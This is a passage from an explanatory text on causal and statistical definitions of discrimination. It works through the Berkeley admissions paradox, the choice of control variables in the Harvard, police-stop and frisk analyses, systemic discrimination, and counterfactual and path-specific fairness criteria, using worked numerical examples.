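The second line divides every term in both sums by P(D = y | s′, c). This step is invalid because P(D = y | s′, c) differs between departments, and dividing the top and bottom of a fraction is only guaranteed to leave it unchanged if every term is divided by the same number. If the step were valid, it would prove the theorem, since the bottom sum would become Σ P(c | s′), which is 1, and the top sum would become a weighted average of ratios that are all at most e^ε.

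An example with two departments shows how department choice can create a gap in overall admissions. Suppose one department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and the other 20 per cent, regardless of sex. Of 100 men, 75 apply to the department with the higher admission rate and 25 to the other. Of 100 women, 25 apply to the first and 75 to the second. The university admits 45 + 5 = 50 men and 15 + 15 = 30 women, a ratio of 1.67. If each number admitted is divided by its department's admission rate, the totals become 75 + 25 = 100 for men and 25 + 75 = 100 for women, a ratio of 1.

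The theorem does hold if department choice is independent of group. Then P(c | s) and P(c | s′) are both equal to P(c), and one can bound each term without dividing by anything:

P(D = y | s) = Σ P(D = y | s, c) P(c) ≤ e^ε × Σ P(D = y | s′, c) P(c) = e^ε × P(D = y | s′)

The adjusted rates from Freedman and colleagues are an example. With the same mix of departments for both sexes, the overall ε is ln(43/39) = 0.10, well below 0.77. But if men and women choose departments alike, department choice cannot cause a gap or a reversal, so the variant is unnecessary.

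Without independence, a weaker bound still holds. Group s has an overall rate of at most e^ε times the highest department rate for group s′, and group s′ has an overall rate no lower than its own lowest department rate. The overall ε can therefore exceed the departmental one by up to the log of the ratio between the highest and lowest department rates for group s′. With the equalized Berkeley rates, this limit is ln(64.4/6.4) = 2.3, and the excess would reach it if every man applied to department A and every woman to department F.

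The theorem also conflicted with the variant's purpose. Foulds and colleagues introduced the variant because overall parity may be undesirable when people choose different departments, and they note that overall disparity can occur in their ideal world once the graph includes such choices. If the theorem were true, perfect fairness within departments would rule that disparity out. The definition is still a coherent version of conditional parity, but the guarantees do not follow from it. In the counterexample, a man is 1.53 times as likely as a woman to get a place, and an outsider who learns that an applicant got in can raise the probability that the applicant is a man from 59 to 69 per cent. A university that reports the departmental ε should report the overall one alongside it.

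### Kruskal's objection

Suppose someone has decided that department choice is a legitimate reason for a gap. Comparing men and women within departments can still give the wrong answer about the committees. Bhadane and colleagues draw attention to an exchange between Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal, printed in a 1977 collection, in which Kruskal objected that something missing from the records might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was the applicant's state of residence. The graph then contains

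sex → department ← state → admission

and department is a collider. A comparison within one department can therefore mix up the effects of sex and state, even if the two are unrelated among all applicants.

The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Kruskal's. Department 1 prefers residents of the state, and department 2 prefers applicants from elsewhere. There are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each sex are residents. The men apply without regard to these preferences, while most of the women apply to the department more likely to admit them.

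| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1, residents | 150 of 250 (60%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |
| Department 1, non-residents | 100 of 250 (40%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Department 1, everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Department 2, residents | 100 of 250 (40%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Department 2, non-residents | 150 of 250 (60%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |
| Department 2, everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

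Every woman is 6 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a man from the same state who applies to the same department. But an investigator without the residence records sees that every department admits 50 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, and both demographic parity and parity within departments hold exactly. If the committees had treated women as they treated men, each department would have admitted 56 per cent of the women (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40), and the investigator would have suspected the committees of bias against men.

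A defender of the 1975 analysis can answer that the example is contrived, because it needs departments with opposite preferences and discrimination that exactly cancels the women's better choices. Bickel's team compared 85 departments, and it would be an odd coincidence if this had happened in most of them. That is a fair reply to the claim that Berkeley discriminated, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody can tell whether it did, because a hidden cause can make moderate discrimination hard to see without exactly cancelling it.

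Residence is only one possible confounder. Bhadane and colleagues mention skills that a particular department values, which would influence both an applicant's choice and the committee's decision. Only 108 women applied to department A, compared with 825 men. If women applied there only when they were exceptionally well prepared, their admission rate of 82 per cent might reflect their preparation and not any favour from the committee. Equal rates for men and women would then have been a sign of discrimination against women. This is another case of the infra-marginal problem, and the data cannot resolve it because they do not include qualifications.

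Bhadane and colleagues work out what the figures can still show if a hidden cause may affect both department choice and admission. Suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission. Then department C would give each applicant the same answer whether they applied as a man or as a woman. No applicant could be both someone C would admit as a man and someone C would reject as a woman, so the shares of these two kinds of applicant must add up to at most 1. Of all male applicants, 4.5 per cent applied to C and were admitted, and of all female applicants, 21.3 per cent applied to C and were rejected. These shares add up to 0.26, the largest sum for any of the six departments, so the data pass the test. Bhadane and colleagues also allowed for chance by drawing a million sets of admission probabilities consistent with the data, and all of them passed.

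They conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable" from these data, because the data fit some models with a direct effect of sex and some without one. An even stronger reason for caution seems to be that applicants were spread over so many departments that the data would have passed the test however badly the committees had behaved. If department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, still far below 1, and no other department could have reached even 0.44.

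Bhadane and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, later papers that use the Berkeley example do not address Kruskal's objection. Recording the hidden cause and comparing men and women from the same state in the same department would reveal the 6 points in the illustration, but this does not help with a cause nobody has thought of.

### Free choice, steering and schooling

If the Berkeley committees were even-handed, whether the gap was unfair depends on why sex influenced applicants' choice of department. Loftus and colleagues accept that applicants have some control over where they apply, but deny that the choice is free of outside influence. Applicants did not choose the society they grew up in, its ideas about what suited women, or how few women they had seen in a profession. On this view, the overall result can be unfair even if no committee was biased.

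Some of those influences acted long before anyone applied. In the spring of 1972, 44 per cent of the men studying letters and science at Berkeley were majoring in fields that required mathematics, compared with 21 per cent of the women. To enter those fields, students needed to have taken algebra and trigonometry at school. A girl whose teachers or parents saw no point in her continuing with mathematics had fewer departments to choose from at 22, though she might still have chosen freely among those.

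A department can also influence who applies to it. Suppose 200 men and 200 women would like to apply to an engineering department with 150 places, but the department is known for treating women badly, and 150 of the women stay away. It admits 60 per cent of the remaining applicants of each sex, 120 men and 30 women, so its ε is zero. If it had not driven anyone away, and had admitted men and women at the same rate, the 150 places would have gone to 75 men and 75 women. Holding department choice fixed here excuses the department for an effect of its own conduct.

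Islam and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss the limits of their framework. They say that gender discrimination differs greatly between areas of study and strongly affects women's choice of college major, and that the framework does not account for these differences. If they are right about majors, discrimination probably also partly shapes women's choice of graduate department, which they offer as a legitimate source of disparity. This does not make the whole difference in choices unfair, because some women would have preferred English to engineering under any conditions.

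In the counterexample, every department admits both sexes at the same rate, so the gap of 15.6 points comes entirely from department choice. Suppose steering causes half of the difference between men's and women's choices. Without it, women's mix of departments would be halfway between their own and men's, and their admission rate would be halfway between 29.5 and 45.1 per cent, or 37.3 per cent. On this mixed view, 7.8 points of the gap are unfair. Parity within departments would leave them in place, while demographic parity would also remove the other 7.8 points, which are fair on this view. A criterion that blocks some causal paths and allows others can represent this view only if it splits the arrow from sex to department in two.

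That calculation assumes that departments could keep their admission rates. But about 400 more women would have applied to A and B, and if those departments still had only 971 offers to make, their admission rate would have fallen from 64 to about 50 per cent, for men as well as women.

Women at Berkeley got in less often partly because the departments they chose admitted few people, and applicants do not control how many people a department admits. If the university had allocated offers in proportion to applications, every department would have admitted 38.8 per cent of its applicants, and men and women would have had equal admission rates whichever departments they chose. A university has reasons not to do this, since laboratories are expensive and some fields lead to more jobs than others, but it has to defend them. Bickel's team had noticed that the fields women entered were less well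 funded, and a comparison within departments takes that funding as given.

The separation of men and women by field continued after the 1970s. In *Degrees of Difference*, a study of American doctorates from 2003 onwards, Weeden, Thébaud and Gelbgiser report that women earn nearly half of research doctorates, but that doctoral education remains deeply segregated by gender. They argue that men and women may also be sorted into programmes of different prestige, which a comparison within fields would miss. Their figures show where people ended up, so people who accept them can still disagree about how much of the pattern is due to preference.

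The answer also depends on whose conduct is being judged. A woman rejected by department F has no complaint against its committee if it treated her the same way as the male applicants. She may still have a complaint against a school that steered her away from mathematics, or against a university that made offers to 46 of the 714 applicants to F but 601 of the 933 applicants to A.

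## Control variables that may themselves carry discrimination

A comparison within Berkeley's departments takes the choice of department as given, though discrimination may have influenced that choice. Any control variable, meaning a factor that an analyst holds fixed when comparing groups, raises the same problem. It may be a non-discriminatory reason for a gap, or discrimination may have harmed people through it.

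*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of their study of frisks in New York, describes two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out a relevant factor that affects the decision and differs between groups. For example, a fair bank can look biased if its loan officers consider payment history but the data don't record it. Included-variable bias, a term from Ayres, arises when the analyst controls for something that should have no bearing on the decision, which can make a biased bank look fair. Adding controls reduces the risk of the first mistake but increases the risk of the second.

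The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, and ruled against the company regardless of its motive. Suppose that 60 of 100 white employees and 20 of 100 black employees had diplomas, and that the company promoted half of the diploma holders and nobody else. It would have promoted 30 white employees and 10 black ones. The gap among employees with the same education is zero, because controlling for education removes the effect of the disputed requirement.

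Jung and colleagues propose comparing people with the same estimated chance of the outcome that matters. A diploma that doesn't predict performance has no influence on that estimate, so it can't justify a gap. They applied this method to police frisks in New York, where black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times white pedestrians' odds of being frisked. Controlling for everything the police recorded before the frisk reduced the figure to 1.2, but controlling for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2. The police records included "furtive movements", which correlated with race but barely predicted weapons.

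Jung and colleagues also tested both methods on artificial data in which race had no direct effect on frisks. The regression with every control correctly found almost no effect of race. But at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians as for white ones, because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Investigating the officers' motives therefore requires the regression with every control, but that regression misses the burden on pedestrians, which the comparison at equal risk measures.

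The remedy requires an outcome that the decision-maker is trying to predict. A frisk has one, since the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. Universities have no agreed equivalent, so the experts in the best-known admissions lawsuit argued over a single control variable.

### The personal rating at Harvard

Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging among other things that it discriminated against Asian Americans. Harvard's admissions officers rate applicants on academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought race had influenced it. Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, included it.

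Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, analyse applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019, leaving out recruited athletes and the children of alumni, donors and staff. Harvard admitted 5.1 per cent of these Asian American applicants and 4.9 per cent of the white ones. Admissions officers gave a high academic rating to 60 per cent of the Asian Americans and 45 per cent of the white applicants, but a high personal rating to 18 per cent of the Asian Americans and 21 per cent of the white applicants. A model that controls only for background shows no penalty for being Asian American. A penalty appears once the model includes grades and test scores, and its size then depends on whether the model also includes the personal rating.

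The table combines their results with those in the federal trial court's *Findings and Conclusions* (2019).

| Model | Personal rating | Estimated effect of being Asian American, compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono | Left out | −1.02 percentage points |
| Arcidiacono | Included | −0.54 points |
| Card | Included | Slightly negative, not statistically significant |
| Card, with one adjustment by the court | Left out | Negative and statistically significant, but well below 1 point |

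Arcidiacono's preferred estimate, which excludes the personal rating, is that an Asian American applicant's chances of admission would rise by 19 per cent if Harvard treated the applicant as white. Including the rating reduces the rise to 10 per cent. The experts also disagreed about other choices, such as whether to include recruited athletes, but removing the personal rating alone made Card's estimate significant.

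The admissions data can't settle whether the personal ratings are discriminatory, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian American applicants have equal grades. Officers give a high personal rating to 300 of the white applicants and 200 of the Asian Americans, and the college admits half of the people with high ratings and nobody else. It therefore admits 15 per cent of the white applicants and 10 per cent of the Asian Americans, but there is no gap among applicants with the same rating. Two explanations fit these ratings and admissions equally well. If 300 people in each group had outstanding personal qualities, the officers underrated 100 Asian Americans, and the 5-point gap measures the college's discrimination. If 300 white applicants but only 200 Asian Americans had such qualities, the ratings were accurate and the college treated everyone alike.

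Arcidiacono and colleagues offer evidence for the first possibility. In Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating, an average Asian American applicant has a 17.8 per cent chance of a high rating, compared with 21.6 per cent if race had no effect. Asian Americans also do better than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that go with a high personal rating, so the researchers expect them to do at least as well on unrecorded ones. The online appendices to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* show that adding controls shrinks the gaps between racial groups in the academic and extracurricular ratings, which suggests that these gaps reflect real differences between applicants. But adding controls widens the gap between Asian American and African American applicants in the personal rating, as it does in the overall rating, where Harvard acknowledges that officers take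 race into account.

Inferring applicants' unrecorded qualities from their recorded ones is a reasonable default, but the court had evidence against that inference here. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, 43 per cent of white students and 37 per cent of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations from teachers and counsellors. The court thought that the letters also differed in ways that their numerical scores missed, and that Arcidiacono's model lacked information from applicants' essays. It also relied on admissions officers' testimony that they had not used race in the personal rating. That testimony carries less weight, since people often don't notice their own bias.

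In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, the court accepted the general rule that analysts should leave out a control that race itself affects, but it found that dropping the personal rating made omitted-variable bias worse. It called the models with and without the rating reasonable. It conceded that the gap in personal ratings had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained", but concluded that most of it probably came from recommendations, school achievements or real differences between applicants, and it ruled for Harvard. Card's rebuttal report had called excluding the rating unjustified, and the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) supported Card on appeal. Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that if courts accept such a control, any institution can discriminate by inventing a rating that penalizes the group it dislikes.

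The appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2023 because Harvard openly used race in admissions, so it did not need to decide whether the personal rating belonged in the model.

The trial court also had to decide whose discrimination counted. If teachers describe Asian American students less warmly because of a stereotype, race affects their recommendation letters, which affect the personal rating, which affects admission. The court acknowledged that such biases might exist in schools but held that Harvard was not responsible for them. On that view, a control variable is legitimate if the bias it carries comes from teachers, but not if it comes from Harvard's own admissions officers.

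### People the police have already stopped

Police records usually cover only people whom officers stopped, so any study of those records controls for being stopped. In 2020 the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the stopped members of each group are no longer comparable, which can hide bias in studies of what happens next, such as the use of force.

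Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black pedestrians behave alike. In each group, 100 do something that would lead officers to stop anyone. Officers also stop 100 black pedestrians for minor behaviour that they ignore in white pedestrians.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 20 | 28 |
| Stops for minor behaviour | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 12 |
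| Uses of force as a share of all stops | 20% | 20% |

The records suggest that officers treat the two groups equally, yet they used force against twice as many black pedestrians. The minor stops seldom lead to force, so they lower the average rate of force in stops of black pedestrians.

The correction that follows from Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's argument needs one more number: the share ρ of black people's stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Here ρ is 0.5. Had the 200 stopped black pedestrians been white, officers would have stopped only half of them and used force against 20 per cent of that half. The effect of race on these 200 people is

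0.20 − (1 − 0.5) × 0.20 = 0.10

or 10 points, where the simple comparison finds none. If ρ were 0.25, the effect would be 5 points. The formula assumes that officers never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if black, and that the two groups behave alike or that the analyst has adjusted for the differences. Stop records alone can't supply ρ, because nobody files a report on a person who walked past undisturbed.

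Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that the problem is less serious if one is careful about which decision is in question. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an arresting officer's report and decides whether to press charges. The arrest comes after the officer's perception of the suspect's race but before the prosecutor's. One can therefore imagine changing the race stated in the report while leaving the arrest as it was, and ask how the prosecutor's decision would change:

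E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

M = 1 means that officers arrested the person, and Y(b) and Y(w) are the charging decisions if the prosecutor believes that the person is black or white. This effect can exist or not whatever the officers did earlier. To estimate it, an analyst needs what Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Here Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, and X is the other recorded facts of the case. Among arrested people with the same X, Z must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the suspect were described as black, and to how the prosecutor would decide if the suspect were described as white. The condition would fail if, for example, prosecutors saw witness statements that the analyst lacked, and such statements were more common in white suspects' cases. The analyst also needs black and white suspects with comparable cases.

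In the pedestrian example, an analyst whose records show why officers made each stop can compare the serious stops by race and find an 8-point gap in the use of force. The analyst can't do the same for the minor stops, because none of them involved white pedestrians. If the records omit the reason for each stop, the analyst again finds no gap, because the condition fails. So discrimination in the stops biases a study of later conduct unless the records contain whatever made the stops differ.

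Even with perfect records, this method would not count the harm of the stops themselves. Officers used force against 12 black pedestrians who would not have been stopped if they had been white. A study of conduct after the stop can show whether officers discriminated from then on, but a complaint by one of those 12 people would begin with the stop. Gaebler and colleagues say their measure corresponds to the legal idea of disparate treatment, which concerns a particular decision-maker's intent. It suits a prosecutor who receives a case from someone else better than an officer who decides to stop someone and then to use force within a minute, although they think it can sometimes apply to officers too, for instance when a driver's licence changes the officer's first impression.

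### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Economists have usually studied one decision at a time, for example by sending employers identical applications under different names. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, propose measures that also include the effects of earlier decisions. Direct discrimination is unequal treatment of people whose records look the same to the decision-maker. Total discrimination is unequal treatment of people who started with the same underlying qualifications, whatever their records now show. Systemic discrimination is the difference between the two, and it covers discrimination by other people or at earlier stages that has altered the records.

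The 2022 version of the paper gives the example of criminal records. If police discriminate, equally qualified black and white applicants will have different records, and an employer who applies the same rule to everybody will still hire them at different rates. Suppose these applicants have the following records and hiring rates.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a criminal record | 10% | 30% |
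| Hiring rate without a record | 50% | 45% |
| Hiring rate with a record | 10% | 10% |
| Hiring rate overall | 46% | 34.5% |

Total discrimination is 11.5 percentage points. If black applicants had criminal records at the same rate as white applicants, the employer would hire 41.5 per cent of them (0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 10). That is 4.5 points below the white hiring rate, so direct discrimination is 4.5 points and systemic discrimination is the remaining 7. An analyst who controls for criminal records measures only the direct part.

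The division depends on whose records one uses. With black applicants' records, the direct part is 3.5 points (0.7 × 5) and the systemic part is 8. The total is the same, but a court would get two answers about how much of the gap the employer caused. Methods that separate effects along each path of a causal graph have the same ambiguity.

*Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies the definitions to earnings. It estimates that black workers earn $2,230 a year less than white workers through direct discrimination and $3,740 less in total, which leaves $1,510, or 40 per cent of the total, as systemic. These figures come from regressions, so unrecorded differences between workers could distort either estimate.

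Bohren and colleagues therefore designed the iterated audit, an experiment that follows discrimination through successive decisions. In their first field experiment, racial discrimination accumulated over rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more by race when workers were inexperienced, which made it harder for the workers they discriminated against to gain the experience that greatly improved later prospects.

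In a hypothetical example with two hiring rounds, employers first hire 40 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of black ones. In the second round, they hire 60 per cent of applicants who gained experience in the first, whatever their race, and treat inexperienced applicants as before. Overall, they hire 48 per cent of white applicants in the second round (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40) and 39 per cent of black ones (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30). An ordinary audit that sent out only experienced applicants' CVs would find no discrimination. If black applicants had gained experience as often as white ones, their second-round rate would have been 42 per cent, so 3 points of the 9-point gap come from the first round.

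The second experiment concerned recommendation letters in science and engineering. According to Bohren and colleagues, differences in how letters describe men and women can lead to systemic discrimination in hiring. The Harvard court described a similar mechanism when it attributed part of the gap in personal ratings to teachers' letters. If stereotypes shaped those letters, that part of the gap would be systemic discrimination by Bohren and colleagues' definition, even if every Harvard admissions officer was impartial.

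Measuring total discrimination also requires choosing a starting point. If the underlying qualification is what applicants can do when they leave school, the total excludes the effects of unequal schooling. If it is their potential, in the sense used by Foulds and colleagues, the total includes those effects, but nobody can observe that potential. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economics literature, describes the systemic part as discrimination in earlier stages of life or in other spheres, which leaves open how far back an analyst should go.

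### Questions to answer before controlling for a variable

Suppose a company audits its pay. Managers rate 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women as excellent. Excellent employees earn $60,000 and everyone else earns $50,000, so men earn $55,000 on average and women earn $53,000. The gap disappears if the auditor controls for the rating.

The auditor first has to decide whose conduct to examine. If the audit covers only the payroll office, which pays people according to the ratings it receives, controlling for managers' ratings is appropriate and the office is not at fault. If the audit covers the whole company, the ratings are part of the conduct being examined, and controlling for them assumes that the managers were fair.

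The auditor next needs to check whether the rating predicts what the company is paying for. Suppose sales figures would justify an excellent rating for half of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Women would then earn $54,000 on average, so sales explain $1,000 of the gap, and the other $1,000 needs another explanation. But sales depend partly on which clients managers gave to each employee. If they gave men the better clients, sales carry the same bias as the rating, and the auditor needs to know how the company assigned clients before using sales as a control.

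Some people may be missing from the data. If women who received poor ratings were more likely than men to resign, the payroll shows a smaller gap than the one the managers created. Records of past employees would help, just as Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's correction needs information about people the police did not stop.

Leaving out the rating could also make a fair company look biased, because the rating may be the only record of how well someone trains new colleagues. Here the whole $2,000 depends on whether the rating is included, so the auditor should report the gap with and without it. The auditor should also investigate how managers arrive at their ratings, for example by having other managers rate the same work without knowing who did it.

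## Fairness defined on causal paths and counterfactuals

The pay auditor had to decide which effects of sex on pay the company could justify. Some fairness criteria include that decision in their definition, so applying them requires drawing a causal graph first.

### Counterfactual fairness

A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write this as

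P(D_{A←a}(U) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_{A←a′}(U) = d | X = x, A = a), for every decision d and every other value a′

U stands for everything about the person that comes from outside the graph. D_{A←a′}(U) is the decision the same person would get if their attribute A were a′, with every effect of that change carried through the graph.

Take the employer who hires everyone scoring at least 10.5 on a test, where one group averages 12 and the other 10. Suppose unfair conditions take exactly two points from everyone in the lower-scoring group, so X = U − 2 for its members and X = U for everyone else. An applicant from the lower-scoring group scores 9.5. Kusner and colleagues follow three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

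1. Abduction: infer U from the record. Here U = 9.5 + 2 = 11.5.
2. Action: change the applicant's group in the equations and leave U alone.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else. The score would have been 11.5, and the employer would have hired the applicant.

If the loss varied from person to person, the first step would give a range of possible values of U and their probabilities.

The employer's rule is not counterfactually fair. Hiring everyone with a U of at least 10.5 would be, and it amounts to a pass mark of 8.5 for the lower-scoring group and 10.5 for the other. If one applicant from each group scores 9.5, the one from the lower-scoring group is hired and the other is rejected, because the same score implies a U of 11.5 for the first and 9.5 for the second. Hiring based on U therefore violates conditional parity among people with the same score.

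Removing the protected attribute from the data does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race. An insurer that also knows each driver's race can correct for the part of the preference associated with race, and in a linear model this makes the prices counterfactually fair.

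Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They assumed that race and sex affect all three, so they could not use any of the recorded scores directly. One of their models infers a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, from the scores. The other uses only the part of each score that race and sex do not predict.

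| Model | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| Scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Scores only | 0.894 |
| Part of the scores that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Counterfactual fairness raised the error by 5 or 6 per cent. To check the first two models for unfairness, the researchers simulated the same students with a different race or sex. The predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because sex had little effect on the scores. This check assumes that the researchers' causal model is true, so it shows that the method works as designed but is not evidence for the model. The survey also covers only people admitted to law school, which can distort the estimated effects of race in the same way as studying only people the police have stopped. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that no data, even from experiments on every variable,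 can fully confirm their equations.

Fair predictions may also leave later outcomes unequal. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) uses the same data and equations but adds the students' responses to the predictions. With a counterfactually fair predictor, the gap between a student's later grades and those the same student would have had with a different protected attribute stayed about as large as before.

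The definition also assumes that one can meaningfully change a person's race without changing anything else about them, which some critics dispute. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different kind of counterfactual to the law school data.

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the protected attribute as unfair, which can be a serious fault. In the earlier example, pollution had made a painful disorder more common among green babies than orange ones. Some of the affected green babies would have been healthy if their mothers had not been green. Treating exactly the babies with the disorder is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it is clearly right.

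### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley admissions case, someone who accepts department choice as resolving has no objection to the path sex → department → admission, but still objects to the direct path sex → admission. Ruling out unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the outcome Y is the only one.

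Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home. A decision is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value would not change the chances of any decision:

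P(D | do(P = p)) = P(D | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means an intervention from outside.

Suppose interviewers rate applicants 4 points lower if their names sound foreign. An employer who hires by the ratings can cancel this penalty by adding 4 points to those applicants' ratings, but this requires keeping the names. Deleting them leaves the penalty in place. In general, if the rating depends on the name through a coefficient β and the employer's hiring score gives the rating a weight of λ, the score must give the name a weight of −λβ to cancel the effect. Deleting the names is enough only if they haven't affected anything else in the file.

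The correction restores only what the applicants lost because of their names. If they also have lower ratings because they went to worse schools, that gap remains. A sceptic would want to remove it too, unless someone had justified treating schooling as a resolving variable. The two viewpoints can therefore give different answers for the same graph. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on observed data can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

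Labelling whole variables is also crude, because the same variable can lie on several paths. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that judging each path separately would be more complete, but they consider it tedious in practice.

### Effects along chosen paths

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, judge each causal path separately. In their example, a construction company is hiring. The applicant's sex should not affect the decision directly or through the number of children the applicant has. But the company can reasonably require a strength test, even though sex affects the results. For an accountant's job, the path through the strength test would also be unfair.

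A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the protected attribute changes along the chosen paths but stays the same along all others. Nabi and Shpitser look for the model that best fits the data while keeping the effect along the unfair paths within set limits, and use it to make predictions.

They applied this to the COMPAS data on reoffending. For illustration, they counted the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. The direct effect multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 for a black defendant compared with a white one. When they limited this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05, the accuracy of their predictions fell from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. Dropping race from the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0 per cent. Someone who also counted the path through prior convictions as unfair, because of where the police patrol, would have had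 a larger effect to remove.

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object that this method discards too much information about individuals. In the construction example, having children may also affect strength, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the number of children and the test results. A strong applicant and a weak one then get the same prediction if they have the same sex and background. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct each affected variable and keep the rest of the information, much as the moving company's scores could be corrected for race.

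Suppose an employer scores each applicant by their strength, minus 2 points for each year spent out of work raising children and 3 more points if the applicant is a woman. On average, women have spent two more years out of work than men. A woman with a strength of 60 and five years out of work scores 60 − 10 − 3 = 47. The correction cancels the 3 points and the 4 points for the two extra years, so she scores 60 − 6 = 54. Her other three years still count against her, as they would for a man.

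On the Adult census data, where the unfair paths run from sex to income directly and through marital status, Nabi and Shpitser's method reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent, while Chiappa and Gillam's kept it at about 80 per cent. With further training, however, the accuracy of Chiappa and Gillam's method fell to that of a model that gives everyone the same answer. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) derived exact formulas for the most accurate predictions that keep a path-specific effect within a set limit.

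### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, divide the gap in decisions between groups into three parts by cause. The direct part follows the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and the indirect part passes through mediators. The spurious part comes from variables that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, such as age when the attribute is race.

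Suppose a university's chance of admitting an applicant is 10 per cent, plus 40 percentage points for a high test score, 10 points for living in the state and 5 points for belonging to group 1. Half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 score high. For historical reasons, 70 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 live in the state, and living there does not affect scores. The university then admits 42 per cent of group 1 (10 + 20 + 7 + 5) and 22 per cent of group 2 (10 + 8 + 4).

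Three steps close the gap between 22 and 42 per cent. If the university treated group 2's applicants as members of group 1, it would admit 27 per cent of them, so the direct part is 5 points. If they also had the test scores they would have had as members of group 1, it would admit 39 per cent, so the indirect part is 12 points. The remaining 3 points are the spurious part, which comes from differences in where the two groups' applicants live. This example is additive, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. When the effects interact, the division depends on which group one starts from, as it did with criminal records and hiring.

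Plečko and Bareinboim apply the idea to Berkeley with a simplified model in which 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments. Science departments admit 80 per cent of applicants and arts departments admit 10 per cent, regardless of sex. The university therefore admits 59 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. This 14-point gap matches the real one, although the admission rates do not, and all of it is indirect. In a rival model, which they attribute to experts hired by the plaintiffs, the choice of department makes no difference and being male adds 14 points to an applicant's chance of admission, so the same gap is entirely direct.

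The overall gap alone cannot distinguish these models. The department figures would, since in the rival model men do 14 points better in both kinds of department. But inferring the direct effect from those figures requires assuming that no hidden cause affects both department choice and admission, an assumption Kruskal questioned.

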